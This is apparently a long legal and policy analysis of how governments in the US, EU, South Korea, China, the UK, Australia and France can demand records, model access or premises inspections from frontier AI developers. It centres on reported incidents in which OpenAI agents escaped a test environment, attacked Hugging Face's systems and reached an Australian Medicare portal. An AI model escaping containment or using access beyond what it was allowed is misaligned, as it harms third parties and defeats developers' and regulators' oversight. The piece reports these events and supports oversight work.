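On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation under his subcommittee's oversight role. He asked OpenAI 16 questions and requested answers and documents by 1 October. The questions covered every occasion since the company's founding on which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. A full answer would disclose much more than OpenAI had published.

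Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately urged OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. That he had to ask suggests the agencies could obtain little on their own. An OpenAI spokesperson replied to both senators that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

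The next Congress may press AI companies harder. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and some of the House members whose requests OpenAI could safely ignore will gain influence over subpoenas. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Iowa, which led the August coalition, and in Kansas and Texas, which belonged to it. The new attorneys general can continue their predecessors' inquiries or drop them.

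### What set the inquiries off

| Official response in 2026 | What set it off | Latest public result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Multistate letter, 4 August | Disclosures by Hugging Face and OpenAI | Alabama followed with its own subpoena |
| Alabama's subpoena, 20 August | The same disclosures | Deadline passed; no outcome reported |
| California's investigation, early September | The same disclosures | Lawsuit filed on 16 November, pending |
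| Hawley's letter, 9 September | METR's published findings on the attack | Deadline passed; no reply, hearing or subpoena reported |
| Florida's motion, 28 September | An existing lawsuit, the attack and later incidents | No ruling reported |
| FTC's demands, 14 October | Unclear; the inquiry began in the summer | No finding announced |

None of these authorities has said that a complaint from the public prompted it to act. Complaints may have played an undisclosed part, and the FTC has not explained why it acted. But most of the public record originates from Hugging Face, which chose to announce the intrusion. If it had not, officials would have depended on OpenAI or an employee to report it.

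Other victims may know less than Hugging Face did. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 third parties about misaligned activity by its models. Some of them may have learned of the problem only from the notice. An attorney general could ask for the full list of recipients and question them directly to get evidence that the developer had not selected.

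### Examining a model through a lawsuit

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, by agreement, examining the agents' behaviour. This is the closest any outsider has come to an inspection, but according to Hawley's letter, the researchers could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity.

Bonta's lawsuit gives him broader powers on paper than the subpoena did, so he may now be able to obtain more. Section 2031.010 of California's Code of Civil Procedure lets each side in a pending lawsuit demand to inspect, copy, test or sample the other's documents, electronic information and property. Each side can also demand entry to land or buildings to examine an object or operation there. Bonta could ask for an expert to run the internal model under supervision, or to see how OpenAI had isolated its test environment.

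OpenAI could object that the demand was irrelevant, too burdensome or a risk to its secrets, and a judge would then decide what to allow and under what conditions. Courts have long protected source code in disputes between technology companies, but a model that has already broken out of one test environment would raise new problems. There is no public sign that Bonta has made such a demand. A settlement would end the opportunity to make one, unless its terms included access.

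Federal agents could also enter with a criminal search warrant if they persuaded a judge that they had probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Unauthorised access to computers is a federal crime, but the main statute requires intent or knowledge. Prosecutors might struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack, since the company did not know it was happening.

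## What can the EU and other governments compel?

California's Attorney General would have to make a formal demand to test an OpenAI model through his lawsuit, and would probably have to defend that demand before a judge. The European Commission can order a developer to give it access to a model without first going to court. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. They range from written questions to fines of 3% of worldwide turnover, but they don't allow officials to enter the developer's offices.

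### Written questions

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider (the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the market) for the documents the Act makes it keep. The Commission can also ask for any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page does not require the Commission to suspect a violation first. A credible letter from a citizen or an official's own reading of a system card could therefore prompt a request.

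A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, the information sought, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission can also fine a company that ignores the request. The company's lawyers may write the answer, but the company remains responsible for its contents. Article 91 doesn't let the Commission summon an engineer to testify, whereas an American investigator can do so with a subpoena.

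The Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending a request, but it doesn't have to. The European Commission's FAQ answer *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers where these dialogues are not sufficient. This is a policy rather than a legal requirement, so a company probably couldn't resist a request because the Office hadn't talked to it first.

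### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two purposes for an evaluation. The Office may check whether a provider complies with the Act, but only if it has found the information gathered under Article 91 insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, without first gathering information under Article 91. A qualified alert from the scientific panel can prompt such an investigation but isn't required.

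If someone complained to the EU's AI Office about OpenAI's missing risk tiers, the Office would have to ask the company for its assessments before testing anything. After an escape like the one in July, the Office could probably treat the matter as a systemic risk and start by testing the model.

The article mentions access to source code and access through application programming interfaces (the channels software uses to send requests to a model) and other technical tools. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies that an access decision can also cover the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and alter the system's state while evaluators interact with the model. The decision can include every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

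The provider must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission may also require it to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, since the provider might otherwise work out from the logs what the Office suspected.

METR and Redwood had no such rights at OpenAI, where they could not query the internal model behind most of the attack. Whether the Commission could demand access to that model is unsettled. OpenAI says it did not intend to release the model, and the Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, with research and testing before that point largely exempt. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The EU's courts do not appear to have considered the question.

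The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can choose them from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts the expert has had with the developer under examination or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also assess the expert's information security. The developer can object that an expert lacks independence but cannot veto the appointment.

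The rule on contracts is sensible, but it creates a shortage of eligible experts, because the people who know most about testing frontier models have mostly learned by working with the companies that make them. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for experience.

### Measures and fines

The European Commission may require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it, according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. The Commission may also require measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern matters such as technical documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. This second power does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the Commission apparently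 has to evaluate a dangerous model before it can make the developer fix it.

The harshest measure has no such condition. The Commission may ask a provider to restrict the availability of a model, withdraw it or recall it wherever this is "necessary and appropriate". It would still have to act proportionately, which would be hard to show if it had never tested the model. A recall would do little about a model whose weights the provider had already published.

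The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning one that appears justified before a full investigation.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million euros, compared with a million dollars per violation under SB 53. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds information, refuses access to its model or ignores a required measure, so a developer can't reduce its maximum fine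 by refusing an evaluation that might expose a breach.

Article 101 is less effective against a company that keeps refusing to comply. It mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as the refusal lasts, but doesn't specify their rate or when the Commission may impose them. A rich developer with something serious to hide could in theory pay a fine and keep refusing access to its model, though it would then risk losing the European market under Article 93.

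### Entry to premises

None of these articles allows the Commission to enter a model provider's premises. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* page lists the articles on supervising model providers, which cover monitoring, alerts, documents, evaluations, measures and procedural rights, but not inspections of premises. The closest power is access to the hosting infrastructure, which the implementing regulation presents as a technical means of testing the model. An implementing regulation also can't create a power of entry that the Act doesn't contain.

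EU legislators usually spell out powers of entry when they want to grant them. This weakens the case a Commission lawyer might make for entry under Article 89 of the AI Act, which lets the AI Office take the actions necessary to monitor providers. By contrast, Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, the 2022 law on online platforms, explicitly lets the Commission enter the premises of very large platforms and search engines, copy their records, seal rooms and demand explanations of their algorithms. A company that refuses an inspection risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover.

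That law could matter for OpenAI because the Commission said in April 2026 that ChatGPT should count as a large online search engine under it, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. But an inspection under that law would have to concern the search service's duties, and it would be hard to argue that those duties cover an unreleased agent's escape from a test.

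National market surveillance authorities, by contrast, can make unannounced visits and enter premises that a company uses for its business, under a 2019 regulation on product safety. The AI Act applied that regulation to AI products and originally gave the AI Office the same general powers over products that a company builds on its own model.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 75a, which spells out what the AI Office may do when it inspects an AI system:

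- enter the company's premises in the EU;
- examine and copy records and data, whatever they are stored on;
- ask staff for explanations and record their answers;
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires.

If someone obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission for entry. The judge may check that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company submits.

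These powers apply to systems, not to models as such. They cover most systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. They also cover systems built into very large platforms and search engines. When legislators considered powers of entry in 2026, they provided them only for systems, and the Omnibus left Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 unchanged. This is the best evidence that the Commission cannot enter a developer's offices to investigate a model.

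In practice, the system and the model may be hard to separate. People in the same office may work on both ChatGPT and the model beneath it, so officials inspecting the system could come across records about the model. Article 75a lets them use what they collect only for the purposes of "this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act. That suggests the Commission could use the records in a case about the model. But the Office has to state the subject and purpose of each inspection, so a company could challenge one that was only a pretext for investigating its model.

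Such an inspection would also have little to enforce yet. The Omnibus postponed the main duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, the Office would mostly check compliance with the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules. An agent that breaks out of a test environment doesn't obviously violate either.

The Omnibus makes a citizen's complaint more useful. After a complaint under Article 85, the AI Office may use its powers over systems even before it opens an investigation, but it may also ignore the complaint. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act*, an early draft by the member states obliged the Office to open proceedings on reasonable suspicion, but a second draft only allowed it to. The final text also leaves the choice to the Office. But when a national authority refers a case, the Office must tell it within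 four months whether it will act, or why it won't.

Frontier developers keep most of their people and equipment outside Europe, beyond the reach of Article 75a. Inspectors in Dublin or Paris might still ask to see files stored abroad that staff there can open. The EU's General Court considered a similar demand in 2024, when the Commission searched the European offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, under a law on foreign subsidies. Nuctech objected to handing over email accounts stored in China, but the court's president refused to suspend the inspection. That was an interim order under a different law, so it is weak evidence of how a dispute over an American developer's servers might go.

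### The requests of August 2026

So far the Commission appears to have used only the first of its powers over model providers, the power to request information. It sent two sets of requests at the end of August, according to Mondaq. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security, including independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the Office's informal dialogues.

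Press reports have sometimes treated the two sets of requests as one. On 11 October Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. If Mondaq is right, the Commission had asked most of those companies about copyright and training data instead. Neither set of requests means the Commission has found a violation.

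The Commission did not name the recipients at first. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch) later reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about attacks by their models. The more specific questions of 6 November went to the same two companies.

The Commission also seems to be preparing for evaluations. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported that the Commission was building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, and was discussing these environments with OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no public record of an evaluation under Article 92, a required measure or a fine, which is unsurprising four months after the powers began.

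### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, links reports to inspections more clearly. Under Article 40, the Minister of Science and ICT may demand documents or send officials to investigate when the ministry suspects a breach of certain duties or when someone reports one. The officials may enter the company's offices and inspect its books, documents and other materials. These duties include managing the risks of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California, although other conditions apply.

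The minister can still choose whether to investigate. The article also has no specific provision for testing a model or obtaining its weights, so officials would have to argue that these were "materials". A company that defies an order to stop or correct a violation faces a fine of at most 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 dollars.

The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It said it would investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights. Korean officials therefore have the entry power that the Commission lacks over model providers, but they are unlikely to use it before late January 2027. Large foreign developers must appoint a representative in Korea to whom officials can send demands, but they need not have a laboratory there that officials could visit.

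China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI also provide for both complaints and inspections, but they don't require a complaint to lead to an inspection. Article 18 lets users complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the rules. Article 19 lets the authorities carry out supervisory inspections. The provider must cooperate, explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its rules for labelling data and how its algorithms work, and give inspectors the technical and data support they need.

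Inspectors must keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential and may not unlawfully pass them on. This helps protect against leaks to competitors, but a foreign developer might worry more about what the Chinese state would do with the developer's designs.

The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public there, so a test that went wrong inside a laboratory could fall outside them. They don't mention entry to premises, but rules that China's Ministry of Public Security issued in 2018 let police enter internet companies' offices and machine rooms to check their network security. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, the authorities can suspend its service. If the service is based abroad, they can arrange for technical measures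 against it, which in practice could mean blocking it.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Parliament has given it no power to demand models or documents or to enter buildings, so if a citizen sends it information about a developer, it cannot compel the developer to respond.

The Institute has nevertheless had better access than some authorities that were due to gain stronger powers. By May 2026, three months before the EU's enforcement powers began, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the British institute was the only European authority to have tested Mythos directly. OpenAI, meanwhile, had voluntarily offered the Commission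 access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model.

Developers have good reasons to cooperate with the Institute, since its staff are experienced and its findings can help a company fix a model before release. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission is least useful when the company has something to hide. The company can choose which model to share and when, and can stop sharing if it dislikes the results.

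Other British regulators do have legal powers. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can require a company to let officials examine how it handles personal data, and can apply for a warrant to enter and search its premises. But the Commissioner would need to suspect a problem with personal data, and a dangerous model may not cause one.

### Medicare in Australia

An Australian inquiry into an OpenAI agent's access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, raises the problem of distance because the affected service and its users are in Australia, while the developer and most of its records are in the United States. The inquiry does not establish that OpenAI broke Australian law.

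If the agent reached patients' information, Australia's Privacy Act 1988 may apply. The Act covers foreign organisations that carry on business in Australia, even if they keep their data elsewhere. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to Australians, so it would struggle to argue that the Act doesn't cover it. It could more plausibly argue that an agent's unplanned visit to a website was not the kind of handling of personal information that the Act regulates.

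The Australian Information Commissioner can require documents and answers, and can enter premises in Australia with consent or a warrant, but these powers would not let officials enter a data centre in Texas. An Australian court could impose a large penalty on OpenAI, but if the company withheld its agent logs, Australia would probably need American help to obtain them. The portal's operator should have its own record of what the agent did there. Investigators might be able to prove the intrusion from that record, but they couldn't use it to determine which safeguard failed at OpenAI.

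### The search of X's offices in Paris

French investigators have already used criminal law to enter an AI-related company's offices. On 3 February 2026 the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit searched the offices of X, Elon Musk's social network, with help from French police and Europol, the EU's police agency. The inquiry began in January 2025 after a member of parliament and a senior official at a public institution reported concerns about X's algorithms. Prosecutors later widened it to include xAI's chatbot, Grok, over Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes.

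The prosecutor also summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews. X denies wrongdoing, and the search did not establish that the company had committed a crime.

This case shows that a third-party report can lead to a physical search even without an AI safety law. French investigators can generally search without the occupant's consent if a judge authorises the search and the suspected offence is serious enough. They can then seize documents and devices.

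Criminal law suits some AI cases much better than others. Distributing illegal images is an offence whether or not a chatbot made them. Failing to carry out a risk assessment usually isn't a crime, and if an AI agent escaped, prosecutors would probably have the same problem proving intent as in the United States. A search of a sales or policy office may also turn up little about a model trained on another continent.

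### The powers compared

| Authority and law | Possible trigger | Records | Access to the model | Entry to premises | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, model providers under the AI Act | Need to check compliance, or a systemic risk | Yes | Yes, including weights and source code | No | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| European Commission, systems built on a company's own model | Official's own initiative, a complaint or a national referral | Yes | Access to the system | Yes, in the EU | Generally 3% of turnover or €15 million, plus daily penalties |
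| European Commission, very large platforms and search engines | Supervision of the service | Yes | Access to algorithms and explanations | Yes | 6% of turnover; 1% for refusing an inspection |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Suspicion or a report | Yes | Not specified | Yes | 30 million won, after a grace period |
| China, generative AI measures | Official's own initiative; users may complain | Yes | Technical and data support | Only under other laws | Suspension of the service |
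| UK AI Security Institute | The developer's agreement | Voluntary | Voluntary | No | None |
| Australia, Privacy Act | Suspected misuse of personal information | Yes | Not specified | With consent or a warrant, in Australia | Civil penalties |
| France, criminal law | A suspected offence | Yes, by seizure | Not specified | Yes, usually with a judge's permission or consent | Depends on the offence |

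## How much notice does a developer get, and can it refuse?

An American developer can lawfully turn away an inspector who has no warrant, unless there is an emergency or a special rule for its industry. It can also ask a judge to review a subpoena before it faces a penalty for ignoring it. In the EU, a developer has a right to be heard, but it risks a fine if it refuses a valid order to open its model to testing.

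### Warrants for workplace inspections

In September 1975 an OSHA inspector asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Its president, Bill Barlow, refused because the inspector had no warrant, although the federal statute did not require one. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for Barlow in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). It held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects business premises as well as homes.

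The Court made these warrants fairly easy to get. An agency can either offer specific evidence of an existing violation or show that it chose the business under a neutral plan. In 1983, for instance, a magistrate found sufficient cause to inspect an Alabama steel plant that OSHA had selected under a programme of periodic inspections, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. There are so few frontier developers that a neutral plan could cover all of them, perhaps once a year in random order. A credible complaint about a particular test could supply specific evidence. But a legislature would first have to authorise the inspections, because a warrant cannot create that power.

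A warrant requirement doesn't necessarily give the company notice. A judge can issue a warrant *ex parte*, meaning without hearing from the company, and the inspector can then arrive unannounced. According to *OSHA Inspection Warrants* (1981), OSHA's rules came to allow inspectors to get a warrant before their first visit, for example if the employer had turned them away in the past. Under California's general law on inspection warrants, however, if a company has refused consent, officials must tell it about the warrant at least 24 hours before the inspection, unless the judge finds that they need to act immediately.

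Officials can learn some things without a warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Barlow's* that an inspector may observe whatever the public can, so an investigator could test the public version of ChatGPT as an ordinary customer. The Court also said that employees are free to report what they see at work and that the government may use it. But if an official asked an employee to copy secret files, a court might treat the copying as a government search.

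### Closely regulated industries

The U.S. Supreme Court allowed mine inspections without a warrant in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). A federal inspector had returned to a Wisconsin quarry company to check whether it had corrected 25 violations. After about an hour, the company's president stopped him and demanded a warrant. The Court reasoned that mine operators can easily hide hazards if warned, and that they know from the Mine Act how often to expect inspectors and which standards apply.

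The Mine Act does not let inspectors force their way in. If an operator refuses entry, the government has to sue, and the judge can protect any trade secrets. But an inspector can still cite the operator for refusing, as the inspector did in this case.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger*, decided in 1987, concerned a police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that turned up stolen vehicles. The Court held that officials may inspect a "closely regulated" business without a warrant if they meet three conditions:

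- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the business;
- inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work;
- the inspection programme is certain and regular enough to replace a warrant, which means that the statute tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a city rule that hotels must show police their guest registers on demand. Police could arrest a hotel owner on the spot for refusing. The Court held that the city must offer owners "precompliance review", a chance to put objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty.

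The majority also noted that in 45 years the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Little wrote in *Opinion analysis* that the decision appeared to narrow the exception for such industries. Google filed a brief supporting the hotel owners.

### The *Burger* test at a frontier laboratory

If a state passed a law letting officials enter frontier AI laboratories without a warrant, a court would first ask whether frontier AI is a closely regulated industry. The state's best argument would be that the danger is great and that a young industry can qualify. In *Dewey*, the U.S. Supreme Court said it would be absurd to always require a warrant to inspect new and dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, simply because their regulation was recent.

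The developer would reply that the regulation is light as well as recent. Burger needed a licence to run his junkyard and had to record every vehicle he acquired, while a Californian developer needs no licence and largely writes its own safety framework. From 2027, Illinois's disclosure statement will be closer to a licence. The developer could also compare itself to a hotel, since most people use its product harmlessly. Under the law as of December 2026, the developer would probably win.

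If the court did treat the industry as closely regulated, the state could easily show a substantial interest in preventing mass deaths or large cyberattacks.

The two sides would argue harder about whether surprise entry without a warrant is necessary. The state could point out that an engineer can delete a log or stop a training run in seconds, much faster than a mine operator can repair a tunnel. But the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Patel*, because police could get an *ex parte* warrant or guard the hotel's register until a hearing. The state could answer that one register is easier to guard than files in several data centres that only the company's staff know how to operate. That is a good argument when an agent is still running, but a weaker one for stored logs, which a court could order the company to preserve.

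A new statute could make inspections certain and regular by requiring two inspections of listed records a year, with extra visits after credible reports. The extra visits would not necessarily make the programme too irregular, since the Court in *Dewey* accepted a system that included inspections after miners' complaints.

Lawmakers would still be wise to require a warrant when a company objects. This would burden inspectors little and avoid years of litigation over whether AI is more like mining or hotels. New York may have to require one, because its highest court relied on the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992) to reject the exception that the U.S. Supreme Court applied in *Burger*.

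### The looser test for subpoenas

A subpoena does not require a warrant, mainly because no official enters the building and the company can object to a judge before it faces a penalty. As with California's subpoenas, the demand generally only has to be relevant to a lawful inquiry and reasonably specific. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said an agency may investigate just to reassure itself that nobody is breaking the law. The justices in *Patel* cited a Justice Department count of about 335 separate subpoena powers in the federal executive branch.

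A company that receives a subpoena usually has weeks to respond. Alabama gave OpenAI 25 days. A company that wants the FTC to narrow or cancel a civil investigative demand normally has to ask within 20 days, or sooner if the answer is due earlier.

A dishonest company could use this time to alter evidence, but anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. A subpoena is therefore a reasonable way to collect existing records, though an investigator can't use it to see how a system was behaving before the company knew about the investigation.

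### Surprise and warning

OSHA (1971) generally forbids advance notice of workplace inspections. It allows exceptions, such as when there is imminent danger or when an inspection needs special preparation or particular staff. Even then, notice normally cannot exceed 24 hours.

Under the workplace safety statute, anyone who gives unauthorised notice commits a federal crime punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, six months in prison, or both. This includes an official who tips off a friend at the company. The National Law Review notes that only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes under the statute and that few cases pass its screening, so the threat may not deter people much.

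The case for surprise inspections at a frontier developer is that some evidence is easy to change. With a day's warning, staff could switch a safeguard back on, end an embarrassing experiment, edit a log or agree on what to tell the inspector.

An inspector who arrives unannounced may find that nobody on duty can safely open the right test environment. Mines are dangerous too, but a mine inspector doesn't usually need the operator to set up a computing cluster first. A model that has attacked another company's systems also needs careful isolation before outsiders experiment with it, and a hurried visit could expose the model weights that the inspector is supposed to help protect.

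An authority could get most of the benefits of both surprise and advance notice by preserving evidence without warning and scheduling the tests for later. It might obtain an order in the morning requiring the developer to keep its logs and the relevant version of the model, copy the most fragile records that day, and return a week later with the right experts. The Court's comments in *Patel* about guarding hotel registers give some support to this approach.

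The response to the Hugging Face attack was slower. The states first jointly asked OpenAI to preserve its records 19 days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. There is no public evidence that OpenAI destroyed anything in the meantime, but a less careful company could have lost important logs through routine deletion.

*Section 331.1* of the California Code of Regulations lists grounds for giving advance notice of ordinary workplace inspections, such as the need for essential staff to be present, but deals separately with inspections that follow an employee's complaint. An AI inspection law should make the same distinction, because an employer with advance notice may try to find out who complained before the inspector arrives.

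### Article 94 and the EU's procedure

Article 94 of the AI Act is a single sentence, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. It gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety checks. RGPD's *Article 94* summarises these as rights to be informed, to present a case and to challenge decisions. In more detail, Article 18 requires an authority to:

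- state the exact grounds for any measure, decision or order;
- send it to the company without delay, and explain how and by when the company can challenge it;
- hear the company first, allowing at least ten working days, unless the matter is too urgent, in which case the hearing must follow as soon as possible.

It is unclear whether the ten days apply before the Commission orders access to a model. A developer could argue that they do, because the order is a formal decision. The Commission could reply that the order is only a step in an investigation and does not determine whether there was a breach. If the developer is right, the Commission can almost never test a model without warning unless the matter is urgent.

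The European Commission's detailed procedural rules, adopted in July 2026, require an access decision to set a time limit. The Commission may extend the limit if the provider gives good reasons before it expires. The developer therefore knows that a test is coming and can be surprised only by what the evaluators look for.

Developers have much stronger rights once the Commission proposes a fine. The Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents cited in the findings, with other people's secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file, except for the authorities' confidential and internal papers. They may not tell the developer what they learn.

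When the rules were still a draft, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for stronger rights of defence and better protection of models. Its concern about fairness is more justified for access orders than for fines, because the final rules contain few safeguards that apply before a developer has to give access to its model.

A developer can challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court, but it must give access in the meantime or risk a fine, unless the court suspends the decision. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

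A developer would also struggle to outlast an investigation. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, or after its end if it was continuous. A request for information or access restarts the five years, but the total can't exceed ten, not counting time spent in court. A report about an older model can therefore still be useful.

### What a developer may withhold

A developer that must comply with an order can still withhold some material. The EU's implementing regulation has no rules on legal privilege or self-incrimination, so the answers in the table come mostly from court decisions in competition and financial cases. Those decisions would probably apply to AI too.

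| Material | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential legal advice | Protected, including advice from a company's own lawyers | Protected if it comes from an independent lawyer qualified in Europe and concerns the company's defence |
| Trade secrets | The company must usually produce them, under limits on disclosure | Much the same |
| Answers that could incriminate an individual | The person may refuse to answer | The person may stay silent if the answer could lead to a criminal or similarly punitive penalty |
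| Answers that could incriminate the company | No general right to refuse | The company must supply facts and documents, but need not admit a breach |

The difference on legal advice could matter to American developers. If an in-house lawyer at OpenAI wrote a confidential memo on whether the company had to publish its missing risk tiers, California's Attorney General probably couldn't obtain it, but the European Commission probably could.

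Privilege protects legal advice but not the underlying facts. An engineer who tells a company lawyer that a test failed can still be made to tell an investigator that it failed. Companies sometimes hire technical investigators through their lawyers to try to keep the report private, but this doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

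A developer can seldom withhold a document from the authority because it contains trade secrets, but they can be grounds for restricting who else sees it. In California, an official who improperly reveals a company's confidential business information from subpoenaed records commits a misdemeanour. Under the AI Act, authorities must request only what is strictly necessary and protect what they receive. If the European Commission wants to disclose something a company calls secret, it must give the company a week to object. It can then overrule the objection in a decision that gives reasons, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

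The American right against self-incrimination protects people, not companies. An engineer who feared prosecution over an escaped agent could refuse to testify about it, but the person in charge of the company's logs could not withhold them because they might incriminate that person. Investigators might therefore get a complete record of what the agent did and no explanation from the person who launched it. Prosecutors can sometimes compel the testimony by granting immunity, although that makes it harder to punish the witness later.

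### The complainant's name

When the OSHA inspector arrived in Pocatello, Barlow asked him whether anyone had complained. Nobody had. OSHA had chosen the business from its general schedule. Routine visits help protect people who do complain, because an employer can't tell from an inspector's arrival that someone has reported it. Frontier developers have no routine inspections, so an unexpected visit would suggest that someone had reported the developer. American workplace and mining law allow the complainant's name to be left off the employer's copy of the complaint, but this would help less when the visit itself points to an informant.

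If the case goes to court, whether to disclose the complainant's name may also become an issue. California's Evidence Code lets the state keep secret the identity of someone who confidentially reported a violation of law, unless a judge decides that the need for disclosure outweighs the need for secrecy. This protection may not cover an employee who warned of a danger that didn't involve a violation of law.

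People who write to the EU should be especially careful about what they attach. Under the European Commission's rules, anyone who voluntarily supplies a document for proceedings over a fine agrees that the developer's side may get access to it. The developer's outside lawyers could then see it unredacted. The Commission can withhold the document in exceptional circumstances, but an insider would be safer removing identifying details before sending it and using the AI Office's anonymous mailbox.

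### Accompanying the inspector and learning the result

American workplace law lets a representative chosen by employees accompany an OSHA inspector. Mining law has a similar rule, and a miner who serves as the representative does not lose pay. The complainant has no right to go along unless colleagues choose them as their representative. An outside campaign group has no right to attend either, although OSHA amended its rule in 2024 to let employees choose an outsider if the inspector considers that person's presence reasonably necessary.

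The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 1903* (2020) also lets an employer insist that, in areas containing trade secrets, the employees' representative be someone who already works there or has the employer's permission to enter. This would suit an AI laboratory, where most of the areas useful to inspect contain secrets. If the employer refuses to let the representative accompany the inspector, the inspector must stop or limit the inspection, and OSHA can then go to court.

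Inspectors can question employees in private. For a researcher who has complained, this is probably better than walking around the office with the inspector, which would reveal who made the report. The researcher could use the interview to explain which log to open, and would be safer still if the inspector also interviewed several colleagues.

After an OSHA inspection, the employer must post any citation near where the violation occurred so employees can read it. Employees can also challenge the deadline for fixing the problem as too long. Someone who writes to California's Attorney General about a frontier developer has no comparable right to learn the result, and may hear nothing unless the Attorney General's office announces a lawsuit or settlement.

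If a downstream provider's complaint led the European Commission to open proceedings over a fine, the Commission must let the provider comment before closing them without a fine. The rule does not apply if the Commission never opens proceedings, and it does not cover citizens, employees or campaign groups that reported the same breach.

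## What must an inspector see, and can private auditors see it?

An inspector with legal power to inspect a frontier developer still has to decide what to examine. A skipped risk assessment leaves gaps in files and calendars, but secret use of an unreleased model may show up only in computing records. Developers have shown some of this evidence to private researchers they invited, but California's Attorney General says they withheld much of it from him.

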